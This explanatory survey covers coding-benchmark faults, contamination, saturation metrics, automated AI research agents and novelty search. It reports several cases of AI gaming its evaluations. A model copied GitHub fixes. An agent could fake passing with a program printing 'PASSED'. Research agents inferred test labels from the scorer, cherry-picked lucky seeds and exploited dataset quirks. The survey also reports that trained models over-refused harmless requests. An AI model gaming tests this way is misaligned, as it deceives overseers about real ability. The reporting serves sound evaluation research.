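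In May 2026 Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, published an audit of Pro's grading. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the solutions really worked. Datacurve itself reports 8% false positives and 25% false negatives, while VentureBeat gives 8.5% and 24%. If these are the shares of wrong solutions accepted and correct solutions rejected, a model that truly solves a fraction $t$ of the tasks will on average score

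$$0.75\,t + 0.08\,(1-t) = 0.08 + 0.67\,t$$

A model that solves nothing would score 8%, and a perfect one would score 75%. The errors cancel out for a model that solves 24% of the tasks, roughly the level of the best models at launch. They raise the scores of weaker models, lower those of stronger ones, and shrink the gap between any two models by a third.

Eight months after launch, however, the top score had reached 80.3%, above the maximum this formula gives for a perfect model. Thirty tasks are a small sample, and a language model can misjudge them, so the true error rates may be lower. But some agents were also passing without solving the tasks. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied official fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, a loss equal to 15.6 points on the full set.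 Looking up answers during the test is reward hacking, and it can happen even if the training data is clean. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its rankings after finding similar copying from the projects' version histories.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Ganhotra complains that the company published its findings for both benchmarks without the task-by-task labels that outsiders would need to check the audits.

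### Version 2

Dan and colleagues, most of whom work for Scale, published a repaired version in October 2026. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks an audit had flagged. They required a task's instructions to state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how to write the code. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official repair, then tried to solve the task from the new wording. The team kept the new wording only if that solution passed. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The table groups these 480 tasks by their main fault.

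| Fault | Effect on scores | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or setup fails | Lowers | 247 |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | Lowers | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers | 15 |
| Tests are too weak to catch a wrong solution | Raises | 34 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | Raises | 22 |
| Miscellaneous | Unclear | 21 |

Far more tasks had faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. The table leaves out cheating, which the team addressed separately by cutting off the internet and grading each solution in a fresh copy of the project. Before that, an agent could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED".

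On the 642 remaining tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, failing four. The weakest of the 11 systems tested scores 87.2%. Harnesses made less difference than Marie's comparison suggests. Two of three models scored within two points of their best under each of three harnesses, although the third model's score varied by 7.5 points.

The repairs may favour some models over others. One of the two audits looked for faulty tasks among the failures of Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so it was less likely to find faults that affected only other models. This cannot have mattered much, because only 39 of the 200 flagged tasks came from that audit alone. A bigger uncertainty is whether the models remember the official repairs, which are older than the models. Blocking the internet does not remove what a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues accept that the full set can no longer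 separate the best systems, and offer a subset of 51 hard tasks on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

Other benchmark makers now use new tasks instead of old bug fixes. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's 113 tasks as written from scratch, with solutions that were never added to the public projects. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 new change requests and released only 24. Nearly half of the tasks come with deliberately lazy, dishonest or unusual solutions that the grader must classify correctly before any model takes the test. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 67.3%, but scores are low partly because Pigott selected tasks that are hard for current models.

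### Measuring contamination with a twin

Newly written questions can also measure how much contamination has inflated scores on an old test, which OpenAI's examples could not do. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues had people write about 1,200 math word problems without help from language models. They designed the new set, GSM1k, to match the popular school-mathematics test GSM8K in style, number of steps and difficulty for humans, and kept it private.

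Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. (The first version of the paper, still widely quoted, reported up to 13.) Several model families lost accuracy at almost every size. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing, which makes the other results more convincing because it suggests that the new problems were about as hard as the originals, unlike the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected.

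Zhang, Da and colleagues also measured how readily each model would generate GSM8K's questions, a sign of memorisation. Models that did so more readily tended to have larger drops in score on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Memorisation therefore explained part of the drop, but probably not all of it, since a developer can also train a model on thousands of similar problems without including the test.

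Ganhotra describes a method that needs no new questions. Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared models' results on two older coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the questions most and least similar to the training data. These gaps probably overstate the effect of contamination, because questions that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

A new test matched to SWE-bench would be much harder to make than one matched to GSM8K, because it would need real bugs of similar difficulty from similar projects. Scale's private tasks, which use start-ups' code, come closest. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale takes the drop as evidence that private code gives a more realistic measure of ability. But nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, and the start-ups' code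 may be harder to work on.

### Does secrecy keep a test useful?

If leaked answers were the main reason that benchmarks wear out, hidden ones should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this pattern in 60 benchmarks for language models. They measured saturation by comparing the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, on a test of $n$ questions:

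$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

The denominator of $R$ estimates how far apart two scores could be by chance. If the top five scores are closer together than that, $S$ approaches 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation ($S$ of at least 0.7).

Benchmarks with hidden test data were about as saturated as public ones. Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert curation, not secrecy, protects a benchmark.

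The finding about secrecy rests on only four private benchmarks. Since 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, that would have been weak evidence that secrecy works, and the lack of a difference is also weak evidence that it does not. The finding about experts is uncertain too, because crowdsourced benchmarks tended to be older and the comparison could not fully separate the effects of age and crowdsourcing. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

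The formula itself partly creates the link with the number of questions, because a larger $n$ lowers $S$ even if the scores stay the same. Ordinary statistics would use $n$ where the formula has $\sqrt{n}$. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep a few enormous tests from dominating, but it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. For the top five systems on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the formula gives an $S$ of 0.47, or moderate saturation. With $n$ in place of $\sqrt{n}$, $S$ would be almost zero, although the best system fails only four tasks. Changing this setting moved more than 80% of the benchmarks into a different category but left their order much the same. The study therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation more reliably than it counts how many are saturated.

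Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. Models can reach the top of a secret test by becoming good at the skill it measures, and Akhtar and colleagues point out that this is progress. Secrecy still prevents a model from learning the answers in training, and GSM1k could not have worked without it. But secrecy doesn't fix a hidden test that requires a function name the task description never mentioned, and it may make such a fault harder for outsiders to find.

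### What the scores are supposed to measure

Even with clean data and correct grading, a benchmark may lack construct validity, meaning it may not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers had come to treat a few datasets, such as ImageNet and GLUE, as measures of general ability in vision or language. The title refers to a Sesame Street picture book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The paper argued that a dataset, like the museum, contains only what its makers chose to collect, so no dataset can stand for general ability, and that researchers should use benchmarks to make narrower claims about specific tasks.

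For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to check how well benchmark makers support their claims. They found that many benchmarks claim to measure something whose definition is disputed, such as reasoning, and that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. One recommendation is that a test should measure only the intended ability. The pylint task fails this standard because passing it depends on guessing or remembering a name.

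Coding benchmarks that have dealt with the known faults can still rank models differently. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.9%, but on ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra leads 63.7% to 46.5%. Different harnesses and settings may explain some of this, and Fable's small lead on the first test could come from memorisation or chance. The tasks also differ. SWE-Bench Pro V2 specifies every behaviour that its graders check, whereas a typical ExpertCrowd-SWE request uses about 150 words to describe a change that took its author 471 lines. Software engineering involves both kinds of task, and one model could be better than another at following a full specification but worse at working out what a colleague wants from a short note.

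## Automated researchers set to raise one score

AI agents that can repair software can also do machine learning research, as long as someone gives them a score to raise. In 2026, several teams ran such agents for days at a time and then tried the winning ideas on other models and data, where some still worked and some did not.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released the best-known of these systems in March 2026. In *autoresearch* (2026), an agent works on a small language model and may edit only one file, which contains the model's design and training procedure. It changes the file, trains the model for five minutes on a single graphics card and checks one validation score. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about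 100 overnight.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better, because a model that predicts text well needs fewer bits. The function that computes the score is in a separate file that the agent must not change. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as a test problem, also forbids its agents to change the time limit or the amount of text used for scoring. Without such rules, the loop would keep an edit that lowered the score by breaking the scoring function, even if the model had not improved.

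Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements that together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%, according to Kahn (2026) in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy's record of how fast his project can train a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Its changes carried over to a 24-layer model and reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

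VentureBeat reports that one researcher asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The theory of validation reuse gives some reason for reassurance, since a list of 20 changes is a short description, but the larger model's results give a stronger one. To match GPT-2, the model had to score at least 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 other tests. CORE is noisy. Seven identical runs of the previous record-holder scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three of them fell short. With the agent's changes, five runs averaged 0.269, although they used about 8% less text per model parameter. That average is about five standard errors above the threshold, so the improvement held on tests the agent had not been trying to pass.

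Other findings have transferred less well. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first tuned a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and then a model almost four times as large on CIFAR-100, which has 100. This was a harder test than Karpathy's move from 12 layers to 24. Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two pictures, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on the first task and raised it by 0.77 on the second. Label smoothing, which teaches a model to be less certain of its answers, also went from harmful to helpful. Either the change of model or the change of data could have caused these reversals. The agent took its old settings to the new task and rechecked them only when a person told it to.

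Some critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good settings and network designs. Karpathy replied that an agent writing arbitrary code and learning from earlier experiments was far more powerful. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) supports his claim. An agent that could change only settings and network design reached 0.98 times the score of a hand-tuned system, while one that could rewrite the code reached 1.10 times. Adding agents to review and criticise the work raised this to 1.82 times.

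Gains are probably harder to find where people have already competed for them. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Anthropic gave its agents a problem from AI safety research. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study a small version of this with two language models. The weaker one learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, with some mistakes. The stronger one trains on those labels, and researchers measure how much it outperforms the weaker one.

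Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. They scored each training method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "method" is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75.

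Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example, the researchers' student would score 64.6% and the agents' student 79.4%.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many scores on reused data, and some of it may come from luck or from exploiting the repeated scoring.

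Many of the agents' ideas are easy to follow. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, records the student's own prediction for each example before training. It estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong, combines the two models' predictions into a better label, trains the student on the new labels and repeats the process. Another, at 0.75, keeps half of the training examples, favoring those whose labels agree with the labels of similar examples. It measures similarity using the student's internal representation of the text. Several of the successful ideas came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

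### Where the winning ideas worked

To test whether the ideas depended on the chat data, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to checking mathematical answers and computer programs. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best idea worked on both tasks. The second worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied heavily on the student model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

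Wen and colleagues also tried the method that combines the student's and teacher's opinions on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they asked for those preferences too crudely, by making the model choose A or B in a single token, but they did not test other ways of asking.

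The coding and production failures look alike, since in both cases the method needed a student model whose predictions were already useful. This differs from adaptive overfitting because the gain can be real on the original model and dataset but depend on a property that others lack. Testing the method on more examples from the original dataset would not reveal that dependence.

### Shortcuts and lucky seeds

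The agents also engaged in reward hacking, and Wen and colleagues describe several kinds:

- Some agents used patterns in how the data had been put together. In the mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to a question was often the correct one.
- Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.
- Some worked out test labels from the scorer's responses to their submissions.
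- On the coding task, some ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

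Each task had an out-of-distribution test, with data from a different source or of a different difficulty, which should catch methods that had learned peculiarities of their training data. The tests missed some shortcuts because those shortcuts also worked on the new data. If every poisonous mushroom in the earlier example had been photographed on a red tablecloth, a program that looked only for the tablecloth would also do well on new species photographed the same way. Similarly, the most common answer can still be a good guess when the mathematics questions come from a harder competition.

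For this reason, Wen and colleagues let the agents optimize their scores only on the chat data, where such tricks had worked least well, and used the mathematics and coding data only to test the finished ideas. An idea developed on chat data and then frozen cannot be tuned to exploit a shortcut that exists only in the mathematics data.

Even without cheating, agents can optimize a poor score too closely. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* calls this "metric fixation". The developers gave the agent additional measures, explained why each one mattered to users, and had people check the results between runs. This reduced the problem, but the agent still had a single target and never assessed whether it was the right one.

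### Several benchmarks at once

Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents the new goal of fixing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They had three to five benchmarks to improve, and another benchmark was kept hidden from them.

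For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the distance to a perfect score that a method had covered, much like PGR. They combined the fractions using a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ numbers and takes the $n$th root. A method with fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of zero, so it ranks below a method that achieves 0.2 on all three. An agent therefore had to make some progress on every benchmark to score above zero.

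The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, which made it much harder to recover labels. They also had to describe each method in writing before learning its score. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden training data. A later check of all 1,601 methods flagged 39 for cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 among their best methods. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might leave fewer signs.

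Some teams worked with only one benchmark, as a test of whether the extra ones mattered. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, one team covered 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on its own benchmark. By the same measure, its method scored 2.0% and −11.9% on two related benchmarks, and the negative score means it did worse than no training. Three other teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark, improved their own scores substantially, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to the other refusal tests.

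The agents in these single-benchmark runs had not seen the test questions either, so the problem was more likely that each benchmark lacked construct validity as a measure of the general behaviour. Two of the jailbreak benchmarks also rewarded models for refusing more requests of every kind. Some of the highest-scoring methods made models refuse most harmless requests as well, and a separate check rejected these methods.

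With several benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems. This result is less impressive for a few problems, such as power seeking, where the held-out benchmark consisted of unseen games from a collection the agents were already using. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods for each problem, and found that the chosen methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

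The chosen methods also did better in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. Nobody had used the audit to select the methods, so it is the most independent evidence in the main study. For two problems, Chen and colleagues also audited methods lower on the leaderboard. The table gives the audit scores, which run from 1 (safest) to 10.

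| Method's position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard were almost as good as the winners, and the difference on deception was within the margin of error. The gains between the middle and the top of the leaderboard may have raised benchmark scores without improving general behaviour much. But four methods for each of two problems are too few to rule out a slow, continuing improvement.

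The safety gains also came with worse instruction-following, which fell for all ten chosen methods and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but their tests were so small that they could miss a drop of around 11 points. The check therefore rules out a collapse in these abilities but doesn't show that the models remained as capable as before.

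Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This time the Petri audit was the target, so it could not also serve as an independent test.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

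For seven of the ten problems, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had published on the relevant problem. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and submitted a written proposal, which the team carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

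The humans could not run an experiment, see the result and try again, as the agents mostly did. Each winning agent method was also the best of about 150. Even if all of them were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high by chance. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest between humans and agents. The result shows that hundreds of low-effort attempts with feedback can beat a few careful proposals without it, at least when scores can be used to distinguish good methods from bad ones. It is not known how the same researchers would have done with 48 hours and a graphics card.

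Starting from human ideas did not help the agents much either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

### Agents that settle on the same idea

Running many agents in parallel is less useful if they all try the same thing. Wen and colleagues sorted their agents' ideas into eleven families and measured the variety with Shannon entropy:

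$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. If nine agents each work on a different family, $H$ is about 3.2 bits. If eight of them choose the same family, it falls to 0.5.

Agents that received no direction soon settled on a few types of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. When each agent started with a different, loosely described direction, the team kept trying varied methods, improved faster and ended with a higher PGR. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of nine under each condition, so some of that advantage could be chance. Asking Claude for a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because that pool was also full of self-training.

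Rewarding a model for its successes can make the narrowing worse. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that proposes research ideas, with experimental results as the reward. The average idea improved but the best ones did not, because the model converged on simple ideas that reliably worked.

The follow-up study found the same narrowing but less sign that it did harm. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one basic approach, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from. This team began with 1.9 bits of variety, compared with 1.5 for a team that shared a single idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Both kinds of team later fell to about 0.4 bits, and neither did better than teams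 given no human ideas.

The two studies may be compatible. In one, agents abandoned their starting ideas after 20 methods, so the results cannot show what lasting variety would have achieved. The problems also differed. Existing papers already contained effective treatments for sycophancy and jailbreaks, so an agent would lose little by copying them, whereas published weak-to-strong methods had recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

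Chen and colleagues also tried to force variety in two runs by letting agents train a model only if an AI judge rated the proposed method as surprising enough, given earlier work. The resulting methods matched or beat the usual ones on the target benchmarks. On the independent audit, the more novel method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. The agents in these runs were still trying to raise a score, unlike in novelty search, an older approach that has no target.

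## Searching for novelty instead of a target

Novelty search comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to candidate solutions, keeps the best ones and repeats. "Best" usually means the highest score on a fitness function, which measures how close a candidate is to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that such a score can block the way to a distant goal. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls. To get the fingers apart, a person must first push them together, so a search that rewarded every increase in the distance between them would never find the way out.

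A score is called deceptive when following it can lead the search into a dead end. Reaching a goal usually takes stepping stones, intermediate results that have to come first, and the score rewards these only if they happen to resemble the goal. The more ambitious the goal, the less anyone knows in advance about its stepping stones. This problem is separate from overfitting, because it can occur even when the score measures the distance to the goal perfectly.

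### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley tested the argument on a simulated robot that had a fixed time to get from one point in a maze to another. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the direction of the goal. An evolutionary method called NEAT improved the networks, starting with very simple ones and gradually adding connections. The harder of two mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal, while the correct route first led away from it.

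They ran NEAT with two kinds of reward and otherwise identical settings. One rewarded a robot for finishing near the goal, measured in a straight line. The other ignored the goal and rewarded a robot for behaving differently from earlier robots. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours found so far, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

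The search compares each robot's behaviour against the current population and an archive of past robots that were novel when they appeared. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was its final position.

Suppose four earlier robots finished at the points (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (6,1), the goal is at (2,2) behind a wall, and $k$ is 2. Robot A finishes at (2,1), where another robot has already been. Its two nearest neighbours are 0 and 1 units away, so its novelty is 0.5. Robot B finishes at (6,5), which is 4 and 5 units from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 4.5. Robot A is 1 unit from the goal and robot B is 5 units away, so the fitness function prefers A and novelty search prefers B. If the way around the wall passes through B's corner, only novelty search rewards the step that matters. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, which widens the difference in novelty to 0.5 against 20.5.)

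As a control, they also ran NEAT with random rewards. Each method had 40 runs per maze.

| Reward | Easier maze, runs solved | Average robots tried | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Random | 21 | not given | 4 |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than rewarding robots at random. A fitness function that measured distance along the corridors instead of through the walls would have made the maze easy to solve, because every step along the correct route would have raised the score. But calculating that distance requires a map of the route, and nobody has such a map for a hard research problem.

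Novelty search also did better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk, although it did not reward walking far. Its robots covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots rewarded for distance, many of which ended up lunging forward without a repeating stride.

### Picbreeder and the case against planning

People have searched in a similar way on Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures. A visitor chooses a picture from a set, the program produces variations on it, and the visitor chooses again. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley reports that over seven years, more than 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images, some of them surprising. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels, though nobody looking for a car would have started with that picture.

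Woolley (2012), Stanley's doctoral student, compared how such images emerge with and without a target. Woolley argues that searching for a target can fail to find it even when it exists, because the search relies on each intermediate step looking more like the target than the last.

Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to science, education and careers in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They accept that targets work for modest goals, where the steps are known. For ambitious goals, they recommend collecting whatever seems new and interesting, because it may be a stepping stone to something nobody had in mind.

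Picbreeder is weaker evidence for novelty search than it first appears. Its users chose pictures that appealed to them, and the novelty formula does not measure appeal. The car is also one success picked out afterwards from thousands of images, so it shows that an aimless search can find something good, but not how often it does so.

### When novelty is worthless

With two outer walls removed from the harder maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for the fitness function, a difference that could easily be chance. Robots could now wander into the empty space outside, where almost any finishing place was new but reaching it did not help them learn to get through the maze. Research has far more room for unhelpful novelty than this maze, because most untried experiments are not worth trying.

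A critic can also argue that the choice of behaviour measure reintroduces the goal, because describing a robot by where it finishes assumes that position matters, and the goal is a position. Lehman and Stanley chose the measure partly for that reason, but their further tests suggest that it did not have to be exact. Recording each robot's position 200 times during its run made little difference. Dividing the maze into 16 squares and treating every robot in a square as identical made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. Describing robots only by their distance from the goal cut the success rate to 11 runs in 40, because robots in very different parts of the maze then looked the same. A behaviour measure therefore has to distinguish the stepping stones from one another, which is hard to guarantee without knowing what they are.

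The experiments also took place in small simulated worlds where failure had almost no consequences. Novelty search tried about 35,000 robots on average before solving the harder maze. No laboratory could run that many physical experiments on the chance that one would be useful. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general, and they suggest using an ordinary objective to refine what it finds.

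One remedy for worthless novelty is a minimal criterion, a basic condition that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. In the maze without outer walls, the condition could be that the robot finishes inside the original boundary. The search would then give no credit for ending up in the empty space outside, while still setting no target within the maze.

Quality-diversity methods bring back a score but use it only to compare similar candidates. In MAP-Elites, the best known of these methods, the user chooses a few features, such as a program's length, and divides their possible values into a grid. As *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) explains, each cell holds at most one program, and a new program replaces it only by scoring higher. A long program with a score of 60 can therefore survive even if a short one scores 90, and may later lead to something better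 than either. The user must still choose the score and the features, so MAP-Elites is better at filtering out worthless novelty than at removing hidden goals.

### Outputs that surprise and teach

Novelty search cannot distinguish interesting surprises from noise. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by defining open-endedness relative to an observer. The observer studies a system's first $t$ outputs and tries to predict a later output $T$, and the loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures the prediction error. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are novel and learnable.

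Novelty means that however far ahead the observer looks, some still later output $T'$ will be harder to predict from the same history:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{for some } T' > T$$

Learnability means that seeing more outputs always improves the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T$$

A television showing random static fails the first condition. Each picture is different, but once the viewer has learned how the static is distributed, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random patterns fails the second, because the old patterns don't help the viewer predict the next one.

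Whether a system counts as open-ended depends heavily on the observer. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could not learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which would find nothing new in them. The loss function determines which features of an output count as interesting. The observer's memory also matters, since having once studied derivatives is little help to a reader who has forgotten what they are. The judgment also depends on the length of time considered. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, stops producing much that is new after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

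Taken literally, the second condition is very strict, because every extra output must help predict every later one. Scientific papers would fail it, since many of them don't help a reader predict the next discovery. The definition allows a system to keep a fixed target. One of its examples is AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. Its goal was always to win, and it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones. Neither condition requires an output to be correct. An observer with no way to check a series of ingenious but false papers could still find them surprising and learn from them, so soundness must be tested separately.

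### AlphaEvolve's archive and evaluator

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines a varied archive of programs with a fixed target. A language model rewrites programs from the archive, and an evaluator, normally code supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program. Higher-scoring programs become the starting points for later ones.

According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the developers say only that the archive draws on MAP-Elites and on island models, which keep several separate populations. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the islands as a defence against premature convergence, in which a whole population settles on variations of one early success. The islands occasionally exchange their best programs. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) explains that OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind,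 also uses its MAP-Elites grid to give the language model a few extra programs as inspiration.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most cases, they had it evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best object it found. One problem was to place 16 points on a plane so as to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest. A four-by-four square grid has a ratio of 4.24. In a few hours, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with a ratio of about 3.59, lower than any previously known.

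Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. Georgiev and colleagues found the system most useful where a smooth score let it improve step by step. They considered it probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Even with a varied archive, the search needs a score that roughly tracks progress.

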